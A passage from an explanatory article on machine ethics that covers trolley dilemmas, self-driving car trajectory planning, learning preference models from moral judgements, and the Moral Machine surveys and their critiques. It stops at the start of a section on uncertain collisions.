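# Teaching machines human moral judgements: self-driving car dilemmas and learning how people want to be governed

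## Trolley problems, self-driving cars and learning from moral judgements

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots behave in morally acceptable ways. In one branch, researchers ask ordinary people what ought to be done in particular cases, then train machines to reproduce or apply these moral judgements. The main test case has been the self-driving car, which drives without a human ready to take over. Researchers have mostly studied crash dilemmas, in which every action open to the car harms someone. Some have since extended the method to government, where a machine might learn which rules people would vote to live under. Moral philosophers invented the original dilemmas without cars in mind.

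### The trolley problem

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it onto one of two tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless the court produces a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five. Foot assumed that people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but that most would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man, and she wanted to know why they would judge the two cases differently.

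One answer was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers used in arguments about abortion. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a foreseen harm even though aiming at the same harm would be wrong. The driver's plan still succeeds if the lone workman survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, but the judge needs his victim to die and would have to kill him some other way if he survived the gallows. Foot had once found this convincing, but she now preferred to distinguish negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, which are generally weaker. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five others, which the driver's case does not justify.

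Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that Foot's account does not fit. She replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would let five people die by doing nothing but would kill one by throwing the switch. On Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone, yet Thomson thought it permissible to throw it. She did not think that a surgeon may cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs for five patients, or that someone on a footbridge may push a fat man into the trolley's path to stop it. She argued that the bystander shifts an existing threat from five people to one, and does so by diverting a trolley, which does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

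In *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays with the same title, Hallvard Lillehammer records that Thomson eventually changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley. He also points out that the puzzle proper always compares two cases that involve the same harms but that most people judge differently. Popular versions that offer a single choice between one death and five leave out this difference in judgement, which is what needed explaining. Foot and Thomson used people's reactions as evidence in a search for principles. A formula that only counts deaths will treat the switch and footbridge cases alike, which most people refuse to do.

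### The tunnel problem

The philosopher Jason Millar adapted the dilemma to a self-driving car in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). The car is carrying you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs into the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

Millar asked both how the car should react and who should decide how it reacts. He thought that people had neglected the second question, and that in many such cases the designer should not decide. The tunnel case is in effect an end-of-life decision for the passenger. In medicine, patients make those decisions, and a doctor who overrides a patient's wishes is guilty of paternalism. An elderly passenger might always choose to die for a child, while most people might choose not to swerve, and Millar considered both choices reasonable.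 He accepted that a car cannot ask its passengers about everything, and suggested that designers, like hospitals, seek consent only when the stakes are serious enough.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car never to swerve is also deciding for the child, who has not consented. Millar's argument is therefore a stronger case against letting the designer decide than for letting the passenger decide. Someone who can claim to speak for both the passenger and the child might have more right to decide than either the designer or the passenger.

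### How a self-driving car picks its path

The tram driver and the passenger in the tunnel know exactly who will die, whereas the software in a real self-driving car can only estimate probabilities. Waymo (2024), the American robotaxi company, says its software perceives the car's surroundings through cameras, radar, microphones and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), predicts what other road users will do, and plans a path through them.

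Planning is the step at which the car settles who bears which risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that anyone can inspect. It works in four steps:

1. The software generates many candidate paths and estimates, for each path, the risk to every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.
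2. It sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable. A path that exceeds a maximum risk is allowed only if nothing better remains, so a car that cannot pass a cyclist safely stays behind.
3. It scores the best available group with a cost function, a formula that normally adds up costs for risk, discomfort and slow progress.
4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the software plans again a moment later.

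Moral values enter through the weights in the cost function. Geisslinger and colleagues built several principles into the risk term, including one that lowers the average risk across everybody and one that reduces differences in risk between people. Suppose that path A exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.004 and the passenger to none, while path B exposes each of them to 0.003. Path A has the lower average (0.002 against 0.003) and path B has the smaller gap (0 against 0.004). Leaving the other terms aside, a car that weighs only the average takes path A. Once the weight on the gap exceeds a quarter of the weight on the average, the car takes path B. Whoever sets these weights doesn't choose a victim, but over millions of journeys the weights affect how much risk cyclists bear.

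In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) measured how such a choice affects traffic by simulating 683 scenarios. Their planner minimised risk from the car's own perspective, from that of other road users, or from an equal mix of both. At one junction, the car turned before another vehicle arrived when the planner used only the car's perspective, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two settings. Compared with using only the car's perspective, the equal mix cut other road users' risk score by 8 to 22 percent and raised the car's own by 7 to 9 percent. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that striking this balance currently falls mainly to the car's designer. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*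 likewise argues that it is reasonable to question the engineers who chose the car's objectives, but absurd to hold the car itself to a duty not to kill.

Companies with cars on the road now rely much less on hand-written formulas. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), describes a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. One reason he gives is that human values are very hard to write in code. His example is a puddle on a two-way road. A sensible driver crosses into the oncoming lane if it is clearly empty, but an engineer will struggle to express in numbers how bad the splash is compared with the danger of the wrong lane. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, although the model has distinct modules, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar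 than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that a separate layer of software checks the paths the model generates. In systems like these, values can enter through the choice of training examples, the rewards and penalties in simulated driving, and the standard the checking layer applies.

### Writing principles in, or learning them from people

Machine ethics faces a difficulty similar to the one Elluswamy had with code. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2017) described two ways to give a machine moral standards. Researchers can extend a formal theory of decisions, such as game theory, to include moral reasoning, or they can gather human judgements and apply machine learning to them. He compared this to an older distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches.

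The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is mostly top-down. Its principles come from ethical theory and the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, and critics can read them and object. But the principles conflict, as paths A and B show, and do not determine how much weight each should get. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) call the lack of agreed principles, which ethicists have argued over for centuries, the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They propose learning a separate model of each person's preferences for many people and letting the models vote, but only where every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

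A machine that learns from people can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. It also learns whatever is in its examples. In PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the creators of the best-known survey of crash dilemmas, compared such machines to children and said the right people have to teach them.

The kind of example a machine learns from also matters. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as writing that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that they learn human values by training on human data. Such data show what drivers do, including speeding and crowding cyclists, and a company can filter out the worst of it only by applying its own standard. When people make moral judgements, they say what ought to happen, and they can do so even for crashes that hardly ever occur. Pedestrians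 can make these judgements as easily as drivers can.

Researchers usually collect these answers through pairwise comparisons, in which a respondent sees two outcomes and chooses the better one. For example, a car whose brakes have failed can either hit a wall and kill its one passenger, or carry on and kill two pedestrians who are crossing against the light. Suppose the respondent chooses the wall. The researcher turns each outcome into a row of numbers and stores both rows with the answer.

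| Outcome | Deaths | Passengers killed | Killed while crossing against the light | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | Better |
| Carry on | 2 | 0 | 2 | Worse |

A preference model is a formula, fitted to a person's past choices, that predicts which outcome that person would choose next. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an outcome's row by a weight and adds the results to get the outcome's utility. The model predicts that the person will prefer the outcome with the higher utility. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match as many of the person's answers as possible. A weight of −1 for each death and 0 for everything else gives the wall a utility of −1 and the pedestrians −2, so the model predicts the wall, which matches the person's answer.

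Other weights also fit the respondent's answer. The respondent may not care about numbers at all, and may think that people who ride in a car should bear its dangers. Asking the respondent to choose between one passenger and one pedestrian on a green light would help to separate the two explanations, because either choice leads to one death. Researchers therefore ask each person to make many comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen.

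Collecting more answers does not help if the data leave out a feature that affects people's judgements. If the data record only deaths, Thomson's bystander and footbridge cases look identical, with one death against five in each. Most people give opposite answers to the two cases, so no set of weights can fit both. A researcher can add a feature for pushing someone, but only after recognising that it might matter. The bottom-up method therefore still relies partly on principles, because whoever chooses the features decides which differences can count. Researchers disagree about this choice, with Noothigattu and colleagues including the victims' age, gender and health, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately excluding such personal characteristics from their estimate of harm.

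### From prediction to authority

This research involves three questions that writers often fail to keep separate: what people prefer, whether a machine can learn those preferences, and whether the machine's answer should decide what happens. Surveys provide evidence on the first question. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors crash dilemmas and recorded their choices. The second question is technical, and researchers can test it by comparing a model's predictions with answers left out of its training data.

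Neither kind of evidence settles whether the model should decide. If most people in some country preferred that cars spare the rich, a model could predict this perfectly, but that would be no reason to build such a car. The National Academies' *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the same distinction between treating the Moral Machine's results as sociological data and using them to program cars.

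If a car endangered only its owner, the owner could decide, as Millar's patient does. But a manufacturer's setting resembles a law, because it applies to a whole fleet and affects cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers who never bought the car or agreed to its terms. States already make rules of this kind. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that an urban speed limit is an implicit trade-off between acceptable risk and the flow of traffic for everyone on the road. Anyone who proposes to set a car's values by public preference therefore has to answer questions about government that would remain even if cars never crashed: whose preferences count, how to combine them when people disagree, what protects a minority that loses, and who may change the result later.

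These problems also arise for machines that don't drive. The philosopher Pamela Robinson imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways, and asks how to deal with moral disagreement about what it should do. Researchers have tried a small version of collective choice in the laboratory. In a project called Democratic AI, they trained a system to design a money-sharing rule that the players in a game would vote for.

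## Surveys of whom people want a self-driving car to spare

Most of what researchers know about public answers to crash dilemmas comes from two projects, both involving Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In 2015 they ran six online surveys about cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Participants said what they thought was right and what they would accept in their own car. A year later, the three researchers, with a larger team, opened the Moral Machine website to the public. Visitors said only what the car should do, but the scenarios varied many more features of the victims.

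### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published their surveys in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces with annotations. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded from the analysis anyone who failed an easy question about the traffic scene, typically a tenth of the sample.

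In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Their median guess of how cars would actually behave was 70, so they expected real cars to protect passengers somewhat more than they thought was moral.

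The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it roughly matched the first survey. Most respondents evidently approved of sacrificing the passenger only if it would save more lives.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a co-worker or a family member beside them. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when a relative was in the car, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 54 to 66). The researchers then asked how likely people were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for a car that would protect them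 even if ten or twenty pedestrians died.

People might have given the low score because they do not want to own any car that would deliberately kill someone, or because they do not want to own one that would kill them. The fourth survey supports the second explanation. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among different programs, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they were to buy it. A program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

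Each buyer would like to ride in a car that protects its passengers while other people's cars minimise deaths. If shops sold both kinds, few people would buy the kind that minimises deaths, and most cars on the road would be the kind that most respondents considered less moral. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to make a choice that leaves everybody worse off if everyone makes it. They compare it to vaccination, where some parents avoid a small perceived risk to their own child by refusing immunisation, and so raise the risk to other children.

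Governments usually deal with social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, and the last two surveys tested how people would respond to this. Among 376 people in the fifth, support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was higher for computers than for human drivers, but it was below the midpoint of a 0 to 100 scale in every scenario, even when a computer could save ten pedestrians (33 to 46). In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they would be to consider buying a self-driving car if the government regulated its choices in this way. The median likelihood was 21 with the regulation and 59 without it.

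The researchers concluded from this that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths, because it could delay the spread of cars that they expected to be much safer than human drivers. This could easily happen. Suppose self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year in a country, and a rule for crash dilemmas would save another 10 a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a thousand years to make up for the lives lost.

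That conclusion assumes that people's answers about buying a self-driving car predict what they would do, and this is the weakest part of the evidence. None of the respondents could buy one in 2015, and the questions asked them to picture their own deaths before saying how interested they were in buying. The researchers warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and might not last.

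A newer survey suggests that the gap shrinks when people also weigh other features of the car. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), 1,032 Koreans chose between hypothetical cars that differed in five ways: whom the car protects in a crash (driver or pedestrian), who is legally responsible, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the owner can personalise the software, and the price. Whom the car protects had no significant effect on how much people valued it. They cared much more about a lower probability of accidents and about making the manufacturer or software developer liable for a crash instead of the driver. This may be partly because opposing preferences cancelled out, since men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to favour cars that protect the driver. But a rule that repels some buyers and attracts others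 would delay the technology much less than the 2015 surveys implied.

### How the Moral Machine collected its answers

Bonnefon and colleagues changed one or two features of a crash at a time. People on a real road also differ in age, sex and health, and some are breaking the law. A dozen such features produce millions of combinations, far more than an ordinary survey can cover. To cover more of them, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built a website that people would visit and share for fun. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories used it in ten languages to make 39.61 million decisions.

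Each dilemma showed a car that could stay on course or swerve. Each choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared the other. The only question was what the car should do, and visitors answered by clicking on an outcome. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

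The site served dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was completely random. The other 12 came in pairs, with two dilemmas on each of six factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or elderly
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status

In each dilemma, the program also set three factors at random: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. The 20 characters also included criminals, doctors and pregnant women, mostly to keep the game from becoming repetitive.

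At the end of a session, the site showed visitors which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everybody else's. Visitors could share this summary with friends, which helps explain how an academic survey reached millions of people. Sharing also meant that who took part depended heavily on whom earlier visitors knew.

### Computing and reading an AMCE

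A single answer can have several motives, so Awad and colleagues separated them with conjoint analysis, which varies many features at random and estimates how much each contributes to people's choices. The estimate for each feature is called its average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE for age is the probability that respondents spare the young characters minus the probability that they spare the older ones, averaged over all the other features that vary.

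The invented figures below show how this works for 1,000 dilemmas. Each is between a young group and an older group, and one of the two, chosen at random, is crossing illegally.

| Who is crossing illegally | Dilemmas | Young spared | Older spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older group | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| The young group | 500 | 295 | 205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 745 | 255 |

Respondents here spare the younger group in 74.5 percent of dilemmas and the older group in 25.5 percent, so the AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. Awad and colleagues found the same value for age in the real data. Lawbreaking cannot explain the overall gap, because it was randomly assigned to both groups equally often.

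In the table, the gap between young and old is 0.80 when the older group breaks the law and only 0.18 when the young do. The AMCE is the average of the two, so it doesn't show on its own whether people still prefer to spare the young when the young are at fault. A programmer who gave a car a fixed bonus for sparing the young would be assuming that this preference persists even then.

The same AMCE can arise from different patterns of opinion, so it does not show what share of people hold a view. An AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young could mean that every respondent spared them about three times in four, or that 49 percent always spared them and the rest ignored age. These situations are quite different for a government, because the first is a mild preference that everyone shares and the second is a firm conviction that about half the public does not hold.

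The size of the effect also depends on which groups are compared. The age factor compares the young with the elderly. For characters who appeared alone, the probability that respondents would spare a girl was only 0.15 higher than for an ordinary adult.

### The strongest and weakest preferences

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to have the car stay on course rather than swerve. Of the individual characters, respondents were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were less likely to spare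 criminals than dogs, but more likely to spare criminals than cats.

The preference for more lives agrees with the surveys of 2015, and the weak preference for pedestrians fits the finding that few people would kill a passenger to save one pedestrian. In a small laboratory study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, the 34 participants also favoured more lives over fewer, humans over pets and pedestrians over passengers, and showed no clear preference between swerving and staying in lane.

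Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for a universal machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers must discuss. They did not argue that governments should simply adopt these preferences, and they noted that favouring the young would break a German rule against choosing victims by personal features. They advised any government that refuses to favour children to have its explanation ready before a self-driving car first kills a child in a crash dilemma.

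### Differences between people and between countries

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues tested whether age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views changed the nine preferences, using data from the 492,921 people who gave this information. The effects were all below 0.1. Women spared women more often than men did, and religious people were a little more inclined to spare humans over pets. No characteristic split people into groups with opposite preferences; older respondents, for example, also favoured the young.

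The researchers concluded that these variations are not essential information for policymakers. That is reasonable for differences between groups, but two men of the same age, income and religion can still answer every dilemma differently, and averaging their answers hides the disagreement. Anyone who wants a separate preference model for each person, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, still has to measure those individual differences.

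Differences between countries were larger. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine AMCEs, put these on a common scale, and used a program that repeatedly merges the most similar countries into larger groups. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries and territories such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
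- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places under past or present French influence.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than those in the other clusters, and respondents in the Southern cluster had a much stronger one. The preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The three clusters differed little in how strongly they preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, or people who obeyed the law over those who didn't.

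The project's public map rescales each preference from 0, for the country where it is weakest, to 1, for the country where it is strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the scores of four of the map's 117 countries.

| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
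| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that the preference for sparing more people was weaker there than in any of the other 116 countries, not that people in Japan were indifferent to the number of deaths. Awad and colleagues plot the original, unscaled figures for this preference on an axis marked from 0.4 to 0.6, so countries near the bottom still leaned clearly towards saving the larger group. Countries differ mostly in how strong a preference is, and much less often in its direction.

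Answers varied with some known differences between societies. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its answers differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save more lives and to save the young. People in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers suppose that people who live where laws are weakly enforced are used to rule-breaking and forgive it more easily.

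Respondents also favoured higher-status characters more strongly in countries with a wider gap between rich and poor, and favoured women more strongly in countries where women's health and survival compare well with men's. Awad and colleagues suggest that everyday inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may shape both a country's economy and its people's answers.

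The reported correlations lie between about 0.3 and 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in countries' rankings unexplained, and the researchers did not claim to have found causes. The result for inequality is still awkward for anyone who wants to program cars from such data, because if living in an unequal society leads people to value the rich more, a car that follows local preferences will reproduce that inequality on the road.

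### Problems with the design

The Moral Machine's large sample makes its results precise but not necessarily representative. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so repeating the experiment with the same kinds of visitors would almost certainly give 0.49 again. But visitors chose to take part, and of those who described themselves, only 27 percent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The worldwide figures also pool all decisions, so countries with many visitors dominate them. Countries in the cluster analysis supplied between 101 and 448,125 respondents each.

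In one of several replies, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the gender, age, income and education of the population in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The order and direction of the nine effects stayed the same, apart from the weak one for passengers or pedestrians. This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main results, at least in the United States. But reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and people who enjoy judging imaginary crashes may think about them differently from people who choose not to take part.

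They also pointed out that the results match established cultural groupings and economic statistics, which would be unlikely if visitors had clicked carelessly. This is better evidence for the differences between countries than for the strength of any preference. Young graduates in Japan and the United States could differ from each other in the same way their compatriots do, and still be more willing than those compatriots to sacrifice one life to save several.

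Their third reply was that the sample resembles the technically minded people who are likely to buy self-driving cars early. This would reassure a manufacturer who wants to know what customers will accept, but it is less helpful to a government, because early buyers' cars will share the road with people who are too old, too young or too poor to buy a self-driving car.

The dilemmas were also much simpler than real traffic. Characters always died or survived as the picture predicted, and the car always knew who was a child, a doctor or a criminal. The researchers called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The assumptions matter because a planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues works with small probabilities of harm. Someone who would spare a child over an adult when the ages and outcomes are certain may not want the car to act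 on a 60 percent guess about a pedestrian's age.

The objection that has drawn the most attention is that visitors had to choose one group or the other and could not answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice made people appear to favour unequal treatment, since most chose equal treatment when they could.

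Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that visitors could show a preference for equal treatment through their pattern of choices. Someone who thinks age is irrelevant can decide on other grounds, and will then spare the young and the old about equally often. If millions of people had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. They also objected that two of Bigman and Gray's options referred to killing people, while the third referred only to treating lives equally.

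Their best evidence was data from the website that they had not published before. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, and 585,531 people moved at least one. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The sliders confirmed the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common position for women, fit people, pedestrians and staying on course.

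Social status was the exception, because visitors had favoured characters of higher status in their choices but asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on. A preference model trained only on the choices would have learned that bias as if it were a moral preference.

The sliders could also have exaggerated how well visitors' stated preferences matched their choices. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices that visitor had just made, and people often leave a setting near where they find it. This makes the result for status more convincing, because people moved that slider away from its starting point. The evidence supports a real preference about age among the site's visitors, but does not show how many would still want it as a rule after considering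 the alternative.

### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The Moral Machine also had a "Classic" mode without cars, which the researchers used to test whether people around the world share the reactions that interested Foot and Thomson. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. Everyone judged three cases in random order. Switch and Footbridge follow Thomson's bystander and footbridge cases. In Loop, which lies between the two, a man can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track that leads back to the five people in danger, and the body of the one person on that track stops the boxcar.

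Averaged across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers think this consistency probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

The 51 percent for Footbridge is surprisingly high, because philosophers have usually assumed that most people would turn the trolley but refuse to push the man. The averages imply that only 30 to 49 percent of these respondents gave that pair of answers. Awad and colleagues mention other research in which younger generations accept the push more readily, but add that the make-up of their own sample may explain the result. Of the roughly 20,000 people who answered questions about themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college.

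People accepted a sacrifice more readily in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to distrust someone who would sacrifice one person to save five, and that being distrusted is worse in a society where friends are hard to replace.

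There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Rahwan said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link. The researchers later acknowledged, in the title of their *Reply to Claessens et al.* (2020), that the footbridge sacrifice may be the only one that sends a bad signal about a person. If so, fear of distrust would not explain the correlation for Switch, which is just as strong.

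The trolley answers agree with the Moral Machine's results on cars. In both, people nearly everywhere lean towards saving the larger number, and respondents in China and Japan do so less than those in the United States. But both studies sampled visitors to the same website, so they share its biases, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

### Everyday risk in eight countries

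An independent survey found much less variation between cultures. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should distribute risk in ordinary traffic, where a collision is possible but not certain. In every country, the vast majority wanted the car to weigh the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimise the probability. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. Respondents in all eight countries also declined to give cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability already justified.

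The social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described also disappeared in all eight countries. Like the Korean survey, this suggests that the conflict between what people approve of and what they want for themselves is strongest when somebody in the scenario is certain to die. A passenger who refuses to die for ten strangers may still accept a slightly higher risk so that the car can give a cyclist more room.

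Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on how self-driving cars should handle risk than on whom they should spare in a crash. This may be partly because weighing the probability of harm against its severity does not require ranking the young against the old or the rich against the poor. Those rankings produced some of the largest differences between countries in the Moral Machine survey, and a car can plan most journeys without them.

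## Experiments on how firm those answers are

If people would answer differently when a question is reworded or repeated a week later, a preference model trained on their answers reflects how and when they were asked as well as what they value. Several research groups have tested how much this matters by changing the options, the certainty of harm, the setting or the day.

### Letting people refuse to rank the victims

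Bigman and Gray tested their objection to the Moral Machine's forced choice by surveying 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each question concerned a single feature. On gender, about half the participants had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

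With two options, participants answered much as the Moral Machine's visitors had, and 87.7 percent saved the women. With three options, 97.9 percent chose equal treatment. These results are compatible because people who think gender should not matter may still be slightly inclined to save women, and that inclination can decide their answer when they must choose between a man and a woman and know nothing else about them. The 87.7 percent therefore shows which way people lean, but not how strongly.

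Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would decide by features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other would also consider the victims' age, gender and status. Of those asked, 89.9 percent chose the first car. This question is closer to a vote on a policy than the Moral Machine's dilemmas are, and is probably a better guide to what people would accept from a manufacturer.

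Awad and colleagues objected in their reply that the option of equal treatment did not mention killing, and suggested an equally accurate wording, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in another survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). The exception was lawbreaking, where 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

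Awad and colleagues pointed out that on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with this wording than with the original. The new wording may not explain all the drop, because the first survey used representative samples from two countries and the second used American online workers. But a change this large matters when the result is meant to guide car design.

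People who agree on equal treatment may still disagree about what the car should do. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside that path, one of them will die even if the car treats them equally. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics play no part in the decision. An impartial car still needs a rule for picking a path, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

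In one experiment, 102 people considered crashes in which the third option named an impartial rule and stated who would die. They chose that option 76 percent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 percent when it was to choose at random, and 61 percent when it was to alternate. Their answers also differed greatly between gender and age. The table compares the percentages who chose the third option under each wording.

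| Third option | Study | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | Bigman and Gray, first survey | 97.9 | 77.3 |
| Decide without considering personal features | Bigman and Gray, second survey | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| Follow a named rule, such as staying on course | Paulo and colleagues | 89.5 | 41.2 |

Nearly everyone wanted the car to ignore gender, however the question was worded. Forced choices reveal a gender preference that most people do not want a car to act on, as with social status in the Moral Machine. But for age, support for the impartial option fell from a large majority to a minority as the wording became more explicit about what the car would do. In the last survey, the other 59 percent of answers favoured saving the young. The three samples differed and the last was small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, there may be no single public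 preference about age. Awad and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that the different methods may be tapping "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

### When a collision is only possible

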